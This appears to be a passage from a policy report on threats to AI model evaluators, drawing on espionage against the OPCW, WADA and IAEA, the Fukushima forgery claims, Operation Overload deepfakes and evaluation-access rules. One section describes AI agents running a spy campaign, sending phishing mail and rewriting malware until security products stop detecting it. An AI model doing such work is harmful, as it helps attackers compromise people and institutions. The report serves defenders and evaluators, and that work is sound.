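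Those who want deeper access reply that evaluators can study a model's internals without receiving a copy of the model. Under structured access, the evaluator sends a program to the developer's servers, which run it on the model and return only the results. Tlaie and Farrell call this "de facto white-box" access. It would let an evaluator measure gradients or search activations while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

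This answers much of the objection, though the developer still has to decide which results to release. An evaluator allowed to run any program could write one that prints out the weights, so the developer has to check or limit the output. An overcautious developer could then block results that reveal a danger. Cryptographic methods that would let the two sides compute on secret data are still too slow for the largest models, and trusted execution environments, which keep data sealed inside a processor, were unproven at that scale when Tlaie and Farrell wrote.

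Tlaie and Farrell would prefer evaluators to work on site, where the developer has most control over its secrets. In March 2025 they called a general system of on-site evaluation "currently unfeasible" because no international body has the authority to arrange it and governments may suspect foreign inspectors of spying. They saw voluntary visits as a workable start.

Governments can also shut evaluators out for reasons of their own. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its newest models, and that Anthropic cut off every customer to be sure of complying. Read literally, the order also covered foreign evaluators, however good their security was.

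### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

The European Union has gone furthest in writing evaluators' access into formal rules. Its AI Act places duties on companies that make the most advanced general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 describes one way to fulfil those duties. The Code is voluntary, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* warns that companies that do not follow it should expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

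Companies that sign the Code must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, summarizes two exceptions in *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). A company may skip outside evaluation if its model is as safe as one that has already passed, or if it cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators must follow strict security and confidentiality rules. In return, they should receive adequate access, which can include activations, gradients, the chain of thought and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Charnock and colleagues note that the Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.

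The Code does not define "appropriate" access for a given model. It refers to best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods, which Charnock and colleagues interpret as AL1, AL2 and AL3. They accept that others may read the text differently. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* sensibly ties the depth of scrutiny to the size of the risk, but this leaves room for argument. A developer could call four weeks of access to prompts and answers appropriate, while the evaluator insisted on seeing activations.

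A developer could also exploit the exception for companies that cannot find an evaluator. Few organisations do this work, and fewer could meet very strict security rules, so a developer that set strict enough rules might truthfully report that nobody qualified. Nothing suggests that a company has tried this, but a shared security standard of the kind Hurel and colleagues propose would make it harder, because evaluators could show that they met requirements the developer had not written.

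The AI Act gives the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, the power to demand information, evaluate models and appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf, so its access does not depend on the Code. Enforcement was due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). RUSI's commentary reports that AI companies are reluctant to give the Office access because it is a regulator. The Office can use what it sees to enforce the law, whereas an evaluator that finds a problem can publish it or refuse to vouch for the model.

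## State espionage against chemical, anti-doping and nuclear inspectors

States have been publicly accused of spying on three of the older inspectorates. Western governments accuse Russian spies of trying to hack the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and of stealing medical records from the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) accuses Iran of collecting its confidential files. Russia and Iran deny the accusations.

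### The car outside the OPCW

The OPCW, based in The Hague, checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. In April 2018 it was working on two cases that mattered to Russia. One was the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer, and his daughter with a nerve agent in England the month before. The other was an alleged chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma by forces loyal to President Assad, Russia's ally, as CGTN's *Moscow to summon Dutch envoy over cyber attack claim* (2018) notes.

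On 10 April, four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, flew from Moscow to Amsterdam on diplomatic passports, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's press conference script, *Remarks Minister of Defense, 4 October in The Hague*. Dutch military intelligence noticed them the next day while routinely monitoring foreign spies. Information from a partner service helped it work out what they were planning.

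The men rented a Citroën, and on 13 April they parked it at a hotel next to the OPCW, with the back facing the headquarters. The boot held equipment for breaking into wireless networks and capturing login details, with the antenna hidden under a jacket. The equipment was running when Dutch officers intervened at 4:45 pm. The officers escorted the four men out of the country the same day.

GRU hackers usually worked from Russia. According to *United States of America v. Aleksei Sergeyevich Morenets* (2018), an indictment filed in a Pennsylvania court against seven GRU officers, the GRU sent a team abroad when remote hacking had failed to capture a login, or when the captured login did not give access to the files it wanted.

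Being close by helps because a wireless signal passes through walls but fades with distance. The signal from an office in The Hague doesn't reach Moscow, but someone in the car park can receive it with a good antenna. An attacker there can record the traffic or broadcast a fake network with the same name as the real one. If an employee's laptop connects to the fake network, the attacker can show the employee a copy of the usual login page and collect the password. One of the officers left behind a backpack containing a Wi-Fi Pineapple, a small commercial device that can imitate networks.

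The team might have needed only an afternoon in the car park to give the GRU weeks of access to the OPCW's network. Its equipment had a mobile data link for remote control, and after successful operations elsewhere the travelling hackers had passed their access to colleagues in Russia, according to the Pennsylvania indictment.

The Dutch government said only that the aim was to undermine the OPCW. The GRU could have used staff email to learn how much the inspectors knew about the Skripal case, or to find documents to publish. The men's travel plans suggest they were also interested in the chemical analysis. They had train tickets to Switzerland for 17 April, and one had searched online for a laboratory in Spiez that had analysed the nerve agent.

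Sending people also exposed the GRU in ways that remote hacking would not have. One officer had kept the receipt for his taxi to the Moscow airport from a street behind his unit's barracks. The team's equipment held records of connections to hotel networks in Lausanne, where an employee of another inspectorate had been hacked in 2016.

Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called the visit routine. He said the men had been testing the Russian embassy's computer systems, according to VOA's *Moscow: Russians Accused of Spying in Netherlands Merely 'IT Workers'*. He added that they had not hidden when they arrived at the airport or checked in to their hotel, according to TASS's *Nothing secret about Russian specialists' Hague trip, Lavrov assures*. TASS also reported that the Russian Foreign Ministry dismissed the Dutch accusation as propaganda.

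The men expelled by the Netherlands had pointed a hidden antenna at the OPCW from a hotel car park, and the Dutch released photographs of the equipment. An embassy may well send for technicians, but that doesn't explain the antenna. Because the Netherlands expelled the men instead of prosecuting them, no court has tested the evidence, and the US charges remain accusations.

The Netherlands, where the OPCW is based, stopped the attack. In its public statement, the OPCW thanked the Dutch government and disclosed that it had seen more "cyber-related activities" since the start of 2018 (OPCW, 2018). It had told its member states and taken measures, which it did not describe. Nobody outside the organization knows whether its network would have withstood the attack. A private evaluator such as METR cannot count on an intelligence service to detect spies in a neighboring hotel.

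### How genuine medical records became proof of cheating

Two of the men in The Hague had worked together before, according to US prosecutors. In July 2016 an investigator appointed by the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) reported that the Russian state had subverted drug testing around the 2014 Winter Olympics. Someone began scanning WADA's network for weaknesses that day. Sports bodies then barred 111 Russian athletes from the Summer Olympics in Rio de Janeiro.

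In early August the hackers emailed eleven WADA employees, posing as the agency's chief technology officer and asking them to click a link to confirm their accounts. About four clicked it. For one fake website, the hackers replaced the *m* in WADA's real address with *r* and *n*, which look much the same in small type. WADA (2016) disclosed that, around the same time, an intruder used a stolen password to open the account of Yuliya Stepanova, whose evidence had helped expose Russian doping. The account was in ADAMS, a database that records where athletes can be found for testing, so an intruder who opens a whistleblower's account may learn where she lives.

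The main theft involved an account that WADA had set up in ADAMS for the Rio Games. WADA first said that phishing had probably exposed a password, in a statement reproduced in the International Paralympic Committee's *WADA updates on cyber security breach* (2016). Prosecutors later described a different method. Two GRU officers flew to Rio in August, while a colleague in Russia researched the wireless routers of a hotel chain where officials were staying. An International Olympic Committee anti-doping official logged in to ADAMS from Brazil on 19 August, and the hackers captured the password. They copied large amounts of data on 29 August and 6 September. The prosecutors' version is probably better informed, because investigators had the equipment from The Hague by then.

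The intruders did not get into the rest of ADAMS, so keeping the Games account separate limited the damage. But that account gave access to the medical exemptions of athletes who had competed in Rio, which was enough for a publicity campaign. WADA also depended on the Olympic committee to administer the account and issue its logins.

The US Anti-Doping Agency had a similar experience. Hackers who stole one official's login tried it on 33 of the agency's systems and failed every time, according to the Pennsylvania indictment. But they got into the official's mailbox, which held more than 90,000 messages, some with summaries of athletes' test results and prescriptions. Staff had copied sensitive facts from the agency's protected databases into email.

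In Lausanne that September, the two officers used a hotel's wireless network to break into the laptop of a Canadian anti-doping official attending a conference. The official happened to look in the "sent" folder and found a message someone else had written, with the phone signature "Sent from my SamsunCopenhagen". By then the hackers were moving from the laptop into the Canadian agency's network, where they remained until at least 24 October.

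On 12 September the hackers began publishing WADA's records under the name Fancy Bears' Hack Team. They claimed to belong to the activist movement Anonymous and accused American athletes of "tainted victories", according to the Associated Press's *WADA confirms another hacking of its athletes database* (2016). Most of the records showed that athletes had therapeutic use exemptions, which are permissions to take banned substances for medical conditions, according to the BBC's *Fancy Bears doping data 'may have been changed' says Wada*. WADA confirmed that none of these athletes had been found guilty of doping, according to the World Olympians Association (2016).

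A hypothetical case shows how the accusation worked. A swimmer has a severe asthma attack shortly before a competition, and her doctor prescribes prednisolone, a steroid that athletes may not normally take during competitions. A medical panel approves the treatment, and her urine test later shows the drug. Her file records a banned substance, a dose, a positive test and an approval. Anyone who publishes the unaltered file under the headline "proof of doping" can make her look like a cheat, because few readers know what the approval means.

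The hackers could also mislead people by choosing whose records to publish. Suppose two teams of 500 athletes each have 20 who hold exemptions. If the hackers publish only one team's exemptions, that team seems to have a drug problem and the other seems clean. The first releases focused on Americans, although the hackers eventually exposed about 250 athletes from almost thirty countries.

The GRU officers contacted about 186 reporters by email or private message to get press coverage, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking*. In the emails, they asked only that reporters name the group and send back a link to the finished story. One reporter tried to get first refusal on future leaks and suggested keywords for searching the stolen files.

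Some of the published data may have been false. In October 2016 WADA said that some of the data in the hackers' PDF files did not match its own database, and that it was still working out how much was wrong. The indictment refers to "many" documents that did not accurately reflect their original form. Neither source gives an example, and the indictment's wording could cover anything from a changed dose to a different layout. The hackers' claim that these records proved doping is stronger evidence of disinformation, because it was false even when the records were accurate.

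An agency cannot easily correct an altered medical record, because it has to reveal the real one. WADA asked athletes to report errors to it privately. A hash commitment would not have let WADA prove a forgery false while keeping the true record secret, since a mismatch might just mean that WADA had supplied the wrong random number. An evaluator would have the same difficulty if someone published a doctored transcript from an unreleased model, because the original would be confidential too.

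WADA shut down all the Rio accounts on the day it learned of the break-in, switched off automatic password resets and hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate. Some ADAMS users then received fake emails in the name of WADA's deputy director general, inviting them to discuss the hack with the agency's president. The FBI seized the hackers' two website addresses in October 2018, two years after the first release.

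### Iran and the IAEA's questions

The IAEA inspects nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. *Iran Used Secret U.N. Records To Evade Nuclear Probes* (Norman and Rasmussen, 2022, *The Wall Street Journal*) reports that Iranian officials obtained some of the agency's confidential reports between 2004 and 2006. The officials made notes on the reports and discussed how to answer the inspectors. Their ideas included falsifying company records and cleaning up sites before an inspection. They said they got the documents through "intelligence methods", which could mean a hacked computer, a bribed employee or a friendly diplomat.

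The newspaper's evidence came from files that Israeli intelligence had acquired in 2018. Israel opposed the nuclear agreement between Iran and the major powers, so it had a reason to show these files to journalists. SpaceWar reported that Israel's prime minister, Naftali Bennett, publicly accused Iran of the theft that same month.

Three years later the IAEA itself made a similar accusation. In a confidential report to member states on 31 May 2025, it claimed "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential IAEA documents. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, said this dated back a few years. According to NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*, he said no when a journalist asked whether the papers were originally Iranian ones that Israel had seized and given to the agency. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis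 of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) adds that the documents included questions inspectors planned to ask at upcoming inspections.

Iran called the accusation slanderous and complained that the IAEA had offered no proof. The *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) sets out Iran's objections to the whole report. Iran has also accused inspectors of spying for Israel. The IAEA is well placed to recognise its own documents, which makes its finding stronger than the newspaper's. But it has not published them, so outsiders cannot check the finding or judge how much the documents helped Iran.

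Knowing an inspector's plans can be enough to defeat an inspection. Suppose a government has 50 sites and hides forbidden equipment at one of them, and inspectors visit five sites chosen at random. They have a 10% chance of finding the equipment. If they come back three more times and choose again each time, their chance over all four visits rises to

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%.

If the government reads each list a week ahead, it can move the equipment to a site that is not on the list, and the inspectors' chance of finding it falls to zero. Their cameras still work, their seals are intact and their measurements are correct, but the government has already cleaned up the site they are inspecting.

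Advance knowledge of interview questions helps a government in a similar way. Inspectors often ask two people separately about the same event, because a made-up story tends to produce contradictions. Officials who have seen the questions can agree on their answers beforehand. The questions also reveal what the inspectors know. If the inspectors plan to ask about a particular workshop, the government learns that a satellite or an informant has drawn attention to it, and may start looking for an informant. It may also decide that a workshop the questions never mention is safe to keep using.

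One defence is to choose sites so late that nobody can steal the plan in time to use it. Inspectors can pick sites at random on arrival, and the IAEA carries out some inspections at short notice or without warning. But the team then has less time to prepare and may arrive without the right equipment or specialist.

AI evaluators can do something similar with test questions. The developer first commits to a fixed version of the model by handing over its hash, and the evaluator then draws 300 questions at random from a pool of 10,000. If a thief had already stolen 300 questions from the pool, only about nine of them would probably appear in the test. However, the evaluator has to write far more questions than it uses, and a thief who steals the entire pool still knows every question that could come up.

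### The dispute over Douma

The OPCW's inquiry into Douma led to a different kind of leak, from its own staff. In March 2019 its fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon there on 7 April 2018. The mission had no authority to name a culprit. Its evidence included two gas cylinders found at apartment buildings. The rebels who held the town had no aircraft, so if the cylinders had been dropped from the air, the Syrian government was probably responsible.

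Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector and engineer, had studied the cylinders and thought it more likely that people had placed them by hand. A group of academics in Britain published his leaked assessment in May 2019. That November WikiLeaks published an email in which another inspector complained about the editing of an earlier draft. The inspector said the edited version overstated the evidence for chlorine, since the samples contained only very small amounts of the relevant chemicals, and left out doubts about whether the victims' symptoms fitted chlorine poisoning.

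The OPCW asked outside investigators to examine the leak of Henderson's assessment. In February 2020 its director-general, Fernando Arias, announced that both inspectors had broken their duty of confidentiality. He said that Henderson had only supported the mission and had never been a member of it, and that the other inspector had left the OPCW before most of the analysis took place. Arias stood by the mission's conclusions. Henderson, who had examined the cylinders in Douma, disputed Arias's account of his role.

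An inquiry into a breach of confidentiality could not settle how the cylinders had reached the buildings. In January 2023 a separate OPCW team, which did have authority to identify those responsible, concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped them and that the gas had killed 43 people. The team had considered whether the attack was staged and rejected that explanation. Its findings are a substantial answer to Henderson, although they came from the organisation he was criticising.

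Governments had taken sides long before then. Russia had claimed since April 2018 that the attack was staged. In January 2020 it arranged an informal meeting of UN Security Council members at which Henderson spoke by video. That October, Western members of the Council helped block a briefing by José Bustani, a former head of the OPCW who sympathised with the dissenters. This spared the OPCW a hostile hearing but let its critics say it had something to hide.

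The leaked assessment and email were authentic, and there is no good reason to think they were meant to deceive anyone. Henderson may have been wrong about the cylinders, but an honest mistake isn't disinformation. If a government presented his assessment as proof that rescuers had faked the attack, it would be claiming more than the assessment could support, because even cylinders placed by hand would not explain how the victims died. Whether that claim is disinformation depends on whether the government believes it, which is hard for outsiders to establish.

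No public evidence links the GRU to these leaks. But if its officers had got into the OPCW's network in 2018, readers would have had more reason to wonder whether Henderson's assessment was a forgery. The OPCW might also have found it easier to dismiss a real dissenter as a Russian tool.

An AI evaluator could face the same problem if two of its researchers disagreed about whether a model had passed a dangerous threshold. It could publish the minority view alongside its finding and reply to it, so that a later leak would reveal little new. But a developer who disliked the finding could quote the minority view against it.

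### AI-assisted espionage in 2025 and 2026

State hackers now use AI for much of the work that the GRU teams did by hand. In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign that ran largely on its Claude models, and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that other kinds of attackers, including criminals and lone individuals, have since adopted the same approach.

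One of its cases involves a Russian-speaking operator whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage. The operator planned or carried out attacks on more than twenty organisations, including ministries, embassies, defence companies and think tanks, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The operator also copied email from at least eight organisations, one of which was an unnamed regional intergovernmental body. Anthropic considers the activity consistent with public reports on Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

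The operator used hotel networks, as the GRU had done in 2016, but did not need to visit the hotels. A GRU team in Rio or Lausanne could work on only a few hotels at a time, and risked arrest. The hackers broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi and changed their DNS records, which tell a computer where to find a website. Guests' devices then connected to the hackers' servers, which could offer them malware disguised as a fix for a technical problem. By combining data from those devices with stolen guest lists, the hackers could pick out targets such as Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers.

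The operator got into email accounts by abusing a login method meant for devices without a keyboard, such as televisions. The victim receives a short code and types it into a genuine Microsoft page, which gives the attacker's device access to the account. Because the page is real, checking its web address does not reveal the attack.

AI agents set up the fake websites, sent the phishing emails and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Other agents checked whether security products had begun to detect the operator's malware, and rewrote it until it was no longer detected. The human mostly refined the agents' instructions. Defenders used to gain time whenever they identified a new piece of malware, because the attackers had to build another. Anthropic warns that a capable attacker may now be able to replace detected malware faster than defenders can respond.

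Anthropic's evidence comes from its own records, which outsiders cannot inspect, and the company has a commercial interest in appearing vigilant. But Microsoft had described the same hotel technique in July 2026, which gives that part of the account some outside support. Anthropic does not name any AI evaluator or treaty inspectorate among the victims, but evaluators' staff also stay in hotels when they attend conferences or visit developers. They can avoid this attack by using a phone's mobile data instead of hotel Wi-Fi.

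## Forged documents and deepfakes about safety checks

The hackers who discredited athletes in 2016 had to steal WADA's records before they could misrepresent them. Forging a document is easier and requires no access to the monitor's systems. The IAEA probably faced such a forgery in 2023, when it was about to publish its review of Japan's plan to release water from the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant.

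### The alleged payment to the IAEA

Three reactors at Fukushima melted down after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami. The water that cooled the damaged fuel became radioactive, and by July 2023 there were 1.37 million tonnes of it, according to Xinmin Weekly's *格罗西疑云* (2023). The plant's owner, TEPCO, filters the water with a system called ALPS, which removes most radioactive substances but leaves tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. TEPCO therefore dilutes the water before releasing it into the Pacific. Japan asked the IAEA to check the plan against international safety standards.

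On 21 June 2023, two weeks before the IAEA published its conclusions, a South Korean online outlet ran a story based on a three-page document that appeared to record a conversation between a senior official at Japan's Foreign Ministry and Masatsugu Asakawa, the Japanese president of the Asian Development Bank. In it, the official says that Japan gave the IAEA more than a million euros to settle disagreements with outside experts. The official also says that the review was always going to find the water "absolutely safe" and that the outside experts were only for decoration. In a rough translation on RNA News, money also goes to IAEA officials, including the director general.

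A second document appeared on a blog a week later. Its anonymous source presented it as an IAEA proposal for revising the final report, and it seemed to show the agency playing down the dangers. Even campaigners who took it seriously were cautious. *A wall of silence*, by NFLA, a group of British local authorities opposed to nuclear power, discusses what the document would mean "if genuine".

On 4 July 2023 the IAEA reported that Japan's plan to discharge treated water from Fukushima met international safety standards. The same day, two South Korean outlets held a press conference in Seoul and claimed that the agency had changed its report on Japan's orders, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese foreign minister to talk Fukushima treated water* (2023). The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2023) repeated their claim of a "black deal", and Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, also reported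 an alleged payment. South Korea's opposition Democratic Party said that Japan had bought off the agency. North Korea then accused Japan of bribery in an official statement, according to Sokolin's *North Korea accuses Japan of bribing IAEA to approve Fukushima water discharge*.

Japan had denied the story the day after it came out. In *Regarding media report of a meeting with an alleged senior official* (2023), Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs described the document as "of unknown origin" and said that no senior official had such a meeting and that Japan made no political donation to the IAEA. In Tokyo, a South Korean reporter shouted a question about the million euros at Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general. Grossi called the idea absurd and said the agency had taken no money. He later said in Seoul that the agency had not written its report to "a Japanese taste or a Japanese convenience",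 according to The Malaysian Insight's *UN nuclear watchdog says no internal dispute on Fukushima report*.

Nobody has publicly shown who wrote either document. Arab News' *Japan denies reported political donations to IAEA* (2023) traces the rumour to the South Korean outlet but no further. The most detailed criticism of the first document comes from Kim Hyun-ki, Tokyo bureau chief of the South Korean newspaper JoongAng Ilbo. Kim's *All against the authority* points out that the official speaks to Asakawa as if to a junior, although nobody at the Foreign Ministry was older than Asakawa or had served the government longer. The document also gives Asakawa's name without a title, which Kim considers absurd in Japan.

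These are good reasons for suspicion, but they come from an opinion column, not a forensic examination. A hurried private note might break the rules of politeness, and a more careful forger would have followed them. Japan and the IAEA would have denied even a real payment. The first document is probably a forgery, given its oddities and unknown source, but nobody has proved it. The journalists who published it may have believed it, in which case only the forger was spreading disinformation.

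### How outside laboratories helped

An agency can hardly prove that it never received a secret payment. Publishing its accounts would not prove this, because a bribe would not appear in them. The IAEA could better answer the accusation that it had fixed the result, because other people had also measured the water.

IAEA laboratories and others in France, South Korea, Switzerland and the United States analysed samples of the treated water for a comparison published in May 2023, the month before the allegation. Their results agreed well with TEPCO's, and none of them found other radioactive substances at significant levels. The Swiss participant was the laboratory in Spiez in which one of the GRU officers in The Hague had shown interest. Falsifying the comparison would have required corrupting several laboratories, including one in South Korea, where public opposition to the release was strong.

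The agency's task force also included outside experts from countries with little reason to favour Japan. TEPCO's *Safety review by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* lists China, South Korea and Russia among them. The checks continued after the release began in August 2023. According to *Involvement of the IAEA During and After the Discharge*, from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, the agency had by December 2025 published five reports comparing measurements, three on the treated water and two on the surrounding environment, and it keeps staff at the plant. In June 2026 Japan and the IAEA extended their agreement to cooperate on the water, according to *Foreign Minister MOTEGI's Meeting, Working Dinner and Signing Ceremony* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

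But a laboratory can only test the water it receives. A host that fills the sample bottles could use its cleanest tank, and ten honest laboratories would agree on a misleading number. *Embassy refutes rumor on China, IAEA and Japan discharge* (Jiang, 2023) quotes a related complaint from the spokesman of the Chinese embassy in Tokyo, who said that Japan had collected, tested and released all the data itself and had not invited China to take part in the analysis. "All" is an exaggeration, since the IAEA made its own measurements, but the point about who takes the samples is fair. In October 2024, experts from China, South Korea and Switzerland joined the IAEA in collecting seawater near the plant, which partly answered the complaint.

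### False claims and real objections

Several claims about the release of treated water from Fukushima were false. Japan's industry ministry, METI, reported in *Regarding Disinformation about the Discharge of ALPS Treated Water into the Sea* (2023) that someone had falsified video of its minister's press conference. In a fact-check carried by SpaceWar, the news agency AFP reported that a graphic supposedly showing the water contaminating most of the Pacific within 57 days dated from the 2011 disaster. A hashtag linked to the graphic drew 700 million views on Weibo, a Chinese social network.

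In December 2023, a TikTok video claimed that an IAEA database showed serious contamination in the seas around Japan and Europe. The numbers were actually counts of tests, as an IAEA spokesperson explained in a fact-check republished by CEDMO. If a monitor took 900 samples in one bay and 30 in another, a map of those counts would make the first bay look thirty times more contaminated, even if every sample was clean. Publishing data protects a monitor against forgery but also gives people more to misread, so it is worth labeling clearly what each number measures.

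Other objections were serious. A panel of scientists advising Pacific island governments argued that TEPCO had measured too few tanks, and too few radioactive substances in them, to know what it was going to release. In Japan, CNIC's *IAEA Report does not justify ocean discharge of contaminated water* (2023), a statement by an anti-nuclear research group, argued that the IAEA had only assessed the equipment and the environmental impact. The IAEA agreed that its job was limited, and its report says that the release was Japan's decision, which the agency neither recommended nor endorsed. A person can therefore accept every measurement and still think that Japan should have kept the water in tanks.

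Critics also questioned the agency's independence without relying on the suspicious documents. Straight Arrow News' *IAEA chief affirms Fukushima water release plan amid concerns* reports that an expert named Liu complained that the agency asked for only limited input from experts and used it only for reference. Grossi replied that the published report was "scientifically impeccable". Japanese journalists asked whether Japan's contributions and the Japanese staff at the agency could have influenced the review. Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Chief Cabinet Secretary Denies Neutrality Allegations in IAEA Report* reports that the government called such claims completely unfounded and said that UN agencies hire people from many countries.

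The question about funding was reasonable. In March 2024 Japan openly promised the IAEA about €18.5 million (The Japan Times, 2024), roughly eighteen times the alleged secret payment. A government that can give so much openly has less need to pay in secret, but a large open contribution may also make an agency reluctant to offend the donor. Kim answers that China, which opposed the release, pays the agency about twice as much as Japan. AI evaluators that depend on developers for model access face similar questions.

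### Operation Overload

Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign that researchers also call Matryoshka or Storm-1679, produces fake videos in bulk, whereas the Fukushima case involved a few pages of possibly forged text. *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (Hanhijärvi, 2026) attributes it to the Social Design Agency, a pro-Kremlin organisation. The campaign imitates news outlets, universities, police forces and individual experts, mostly to weaken support for Ukraine and influence politics in Europe and the United States.

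Forgers typically take real footage of an academic, keep the picture, and replace or extend the speech with an AI copy of the person's voice. One fake used a video from a school's official YouTube channel in which a researcher named Bourdon talked about a prize she had won. In the fake she seemed to be talking about the German elections, according to Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*. Alan Read, a professor at King's College London, found a fake of himself when an unknown account tagged him in a video. He appeared to attack the French president and compare the European Union to the Titanic, according to tportal's *Nasljednici Wagnerove 'tvornice trolova' sada koriste novu tehnologiju za sijanje kaosa*.

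The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London-based research group, examined 135 of the campaign's posts on X from the first three months of 2025. ISD's *Stolen voices* (2025) found that the posts imitated 81 organisations. About 40% of the videos combined what seemed to be real footage with AI-generated audio. The forgers copied academics' voices about four times as often as those of people in other fields. ISD suggests that academics make good targets because viewers trust experts but rarely know what a particular one looks or sounds like. The same reasoning applies to an AI evaluator's staff.

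CheckFirst's *Operation Overload*, written with the research organisation Reset Tech, covers a longer period. It counts nearly 600 fake items since September 2024, which impersonated more than 180 people and institutions. The campaign also sent over 700 emails to journalists and fact-checkers, apparently to make them waste time checking its fakes. These counts come from overlapping samples, so they can't be added together, and none covers the whole campaign.

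Most of the fakes reached few real people. Only one post in ISD's first sample spread widely, with over 4.2 million views. It falsely claimed that the US aid agency USAID had paid for celebrities to visit Ukraine, and it spread quickly after a well-known conspiracy account shared it. ISD's *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025) covered the next three months and found no significant engagement from real users with the posts that were still online. X had removed 73% of the posts in that sample, up from about 20% in the first, and TikTok and Bluesky had removed more than 90%. The campaign had also shifted from imitating individuals, who appeared in only 7% of its posts, towards imitating news outlets.

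The Matryoshka operation was still active in the autumn of 2026, before the US midterm elections. The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* describes 16 videos with a CNN logo in which celebrities seemed to insult Democrats. Another fake video used the Mother Jones logo and showed the magazine's editor-in-chief praising a supposed leak about CNN (Mother Jones, 2026). X displayed 155,000 views for that video within a day, but researchers told the magazine that such figures were probably inflated. Bloomberg studied 130 of the campaign's fakes from September and October. One had 155,300 views but only two likes and no reposts, according to UA.News' *Researchers uncover inflated views of fakes about US Democrats*. That many real viewers would normally leave far more reactions.

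As of December 2026, there is no publicly known case of a deepfake of an AI evaluator, its staff or its tests. The closest case is probably that of TA419, Proofpoint's name for a group of hackers who impersonated an Anthropic employee using only text, to steal a login rather than to discredit anyone. A small deepfake campaign could have escaped notice, and anyone can download talks by evaluators' researchers and copy their voices.

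### Can people tell?

Fortune (2025) claims that deepfakes can now reliably fool ordinary viewers in low-resolution video calls and on social media. It offers no experimental evidence, but researchers had already found that people were bad at spotting older, cruder fakes.

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024) combined the results of 56 papers with 86,155 participants in total. On average, people judged correctly 55.5% of the time, with an uncertainty range of 48.9% to 62.1%. This was not clearly better than guessing, which would give about 50%. People did slightly better with audio (62%) than with video (57%).

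People did better with voices in Mai and colleagues' *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (2023), where 529 people listened to clips in English or Mandarin and recognised the fakes 73% of the time. Hearing examples of fakes beforehand helped only a little. In *Fooled twice* (2021), by Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra, 210 participants tended to mistake fake videos for real ones and overestimated their ability to tell the difference. Offering them money for correct answers did not help.

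Participants in deepfake detection experiments know that some of the clips are fake, whereas someone scrolling on a phone may not consider the possibility. But someone who sees a video outside an experiment can look up who posted it or wait for a reply from the person in it, which most experiments do not allow. An evaluator needs evidence from outside the video, because it can't count on the public to notice a fake or on its own staff to judge one by eye.

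### A hypothetical fake on launch day

Suppose an evaluator tests a new model with 400 dangerous requests, and the model complies with six of them, or 1.5%. The agreed limit is 2%, so the model passes. On the morning of its release, an anonymous account posts a blurry video of Maria, one of the evaluator's researchers. She appears to tell a friend in a café that the model actually complied with 31 requests and that her team changed 25 failures to passes after the test. The video is a deepfake, but at first only Maria and the forger know that.

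The evaluator had digitally signed its report. The signature would have exposed a fake "corrected report", but it cannot refute a supposed secret confession, which nobody would sign. It also does not show that the report is right, because an evaluator that had rigged the test would have signed its report too.

The evaluator then looks for a provenance label. Under the Content Credentials standard, which Adobe, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and others support, a camera or editing program can attach a signed record of how it made or changed a file. Some AI video generators add a label that identifies the video as AI-made, but a careful forger would remove it or use a generator that does not add one. The café video's lack of a label does not show that it is fake, because most real videos have none and many websites remove labels when people upload files. Even a genuine camera label would not prove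 the video was real, since someone could film a deepfake playing on a good screen.

Publishing an original cannot help Maria, because the café scene has none. It would help if the forger had put a new voice on one of the evaluator's public talks, as Operation Overload often does. The evaluator has labelled originals of those talks and could publish the one whose pictures match the fake, which would expose it.

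A public log of test records is more useful, because the video contains a specific claim that the log can contradict. On the day the test ended, the evaluator added a secret random number to each of the 400 transcripts and computed a fingerprint of each result. It then computed a new fingerprint from each pair of fingerprints and repeated this until only one remained. This structure is called a Merkle tree. The evaluator published the final fingerprint in a log where people can add entries but cannot change old ones without others noticing. To prove later that a transcript was among the 400, the evaluator needs to show at most nine other fingerprints, because nine rounds of pairing are enough for up to 2⁹ = 512 records.

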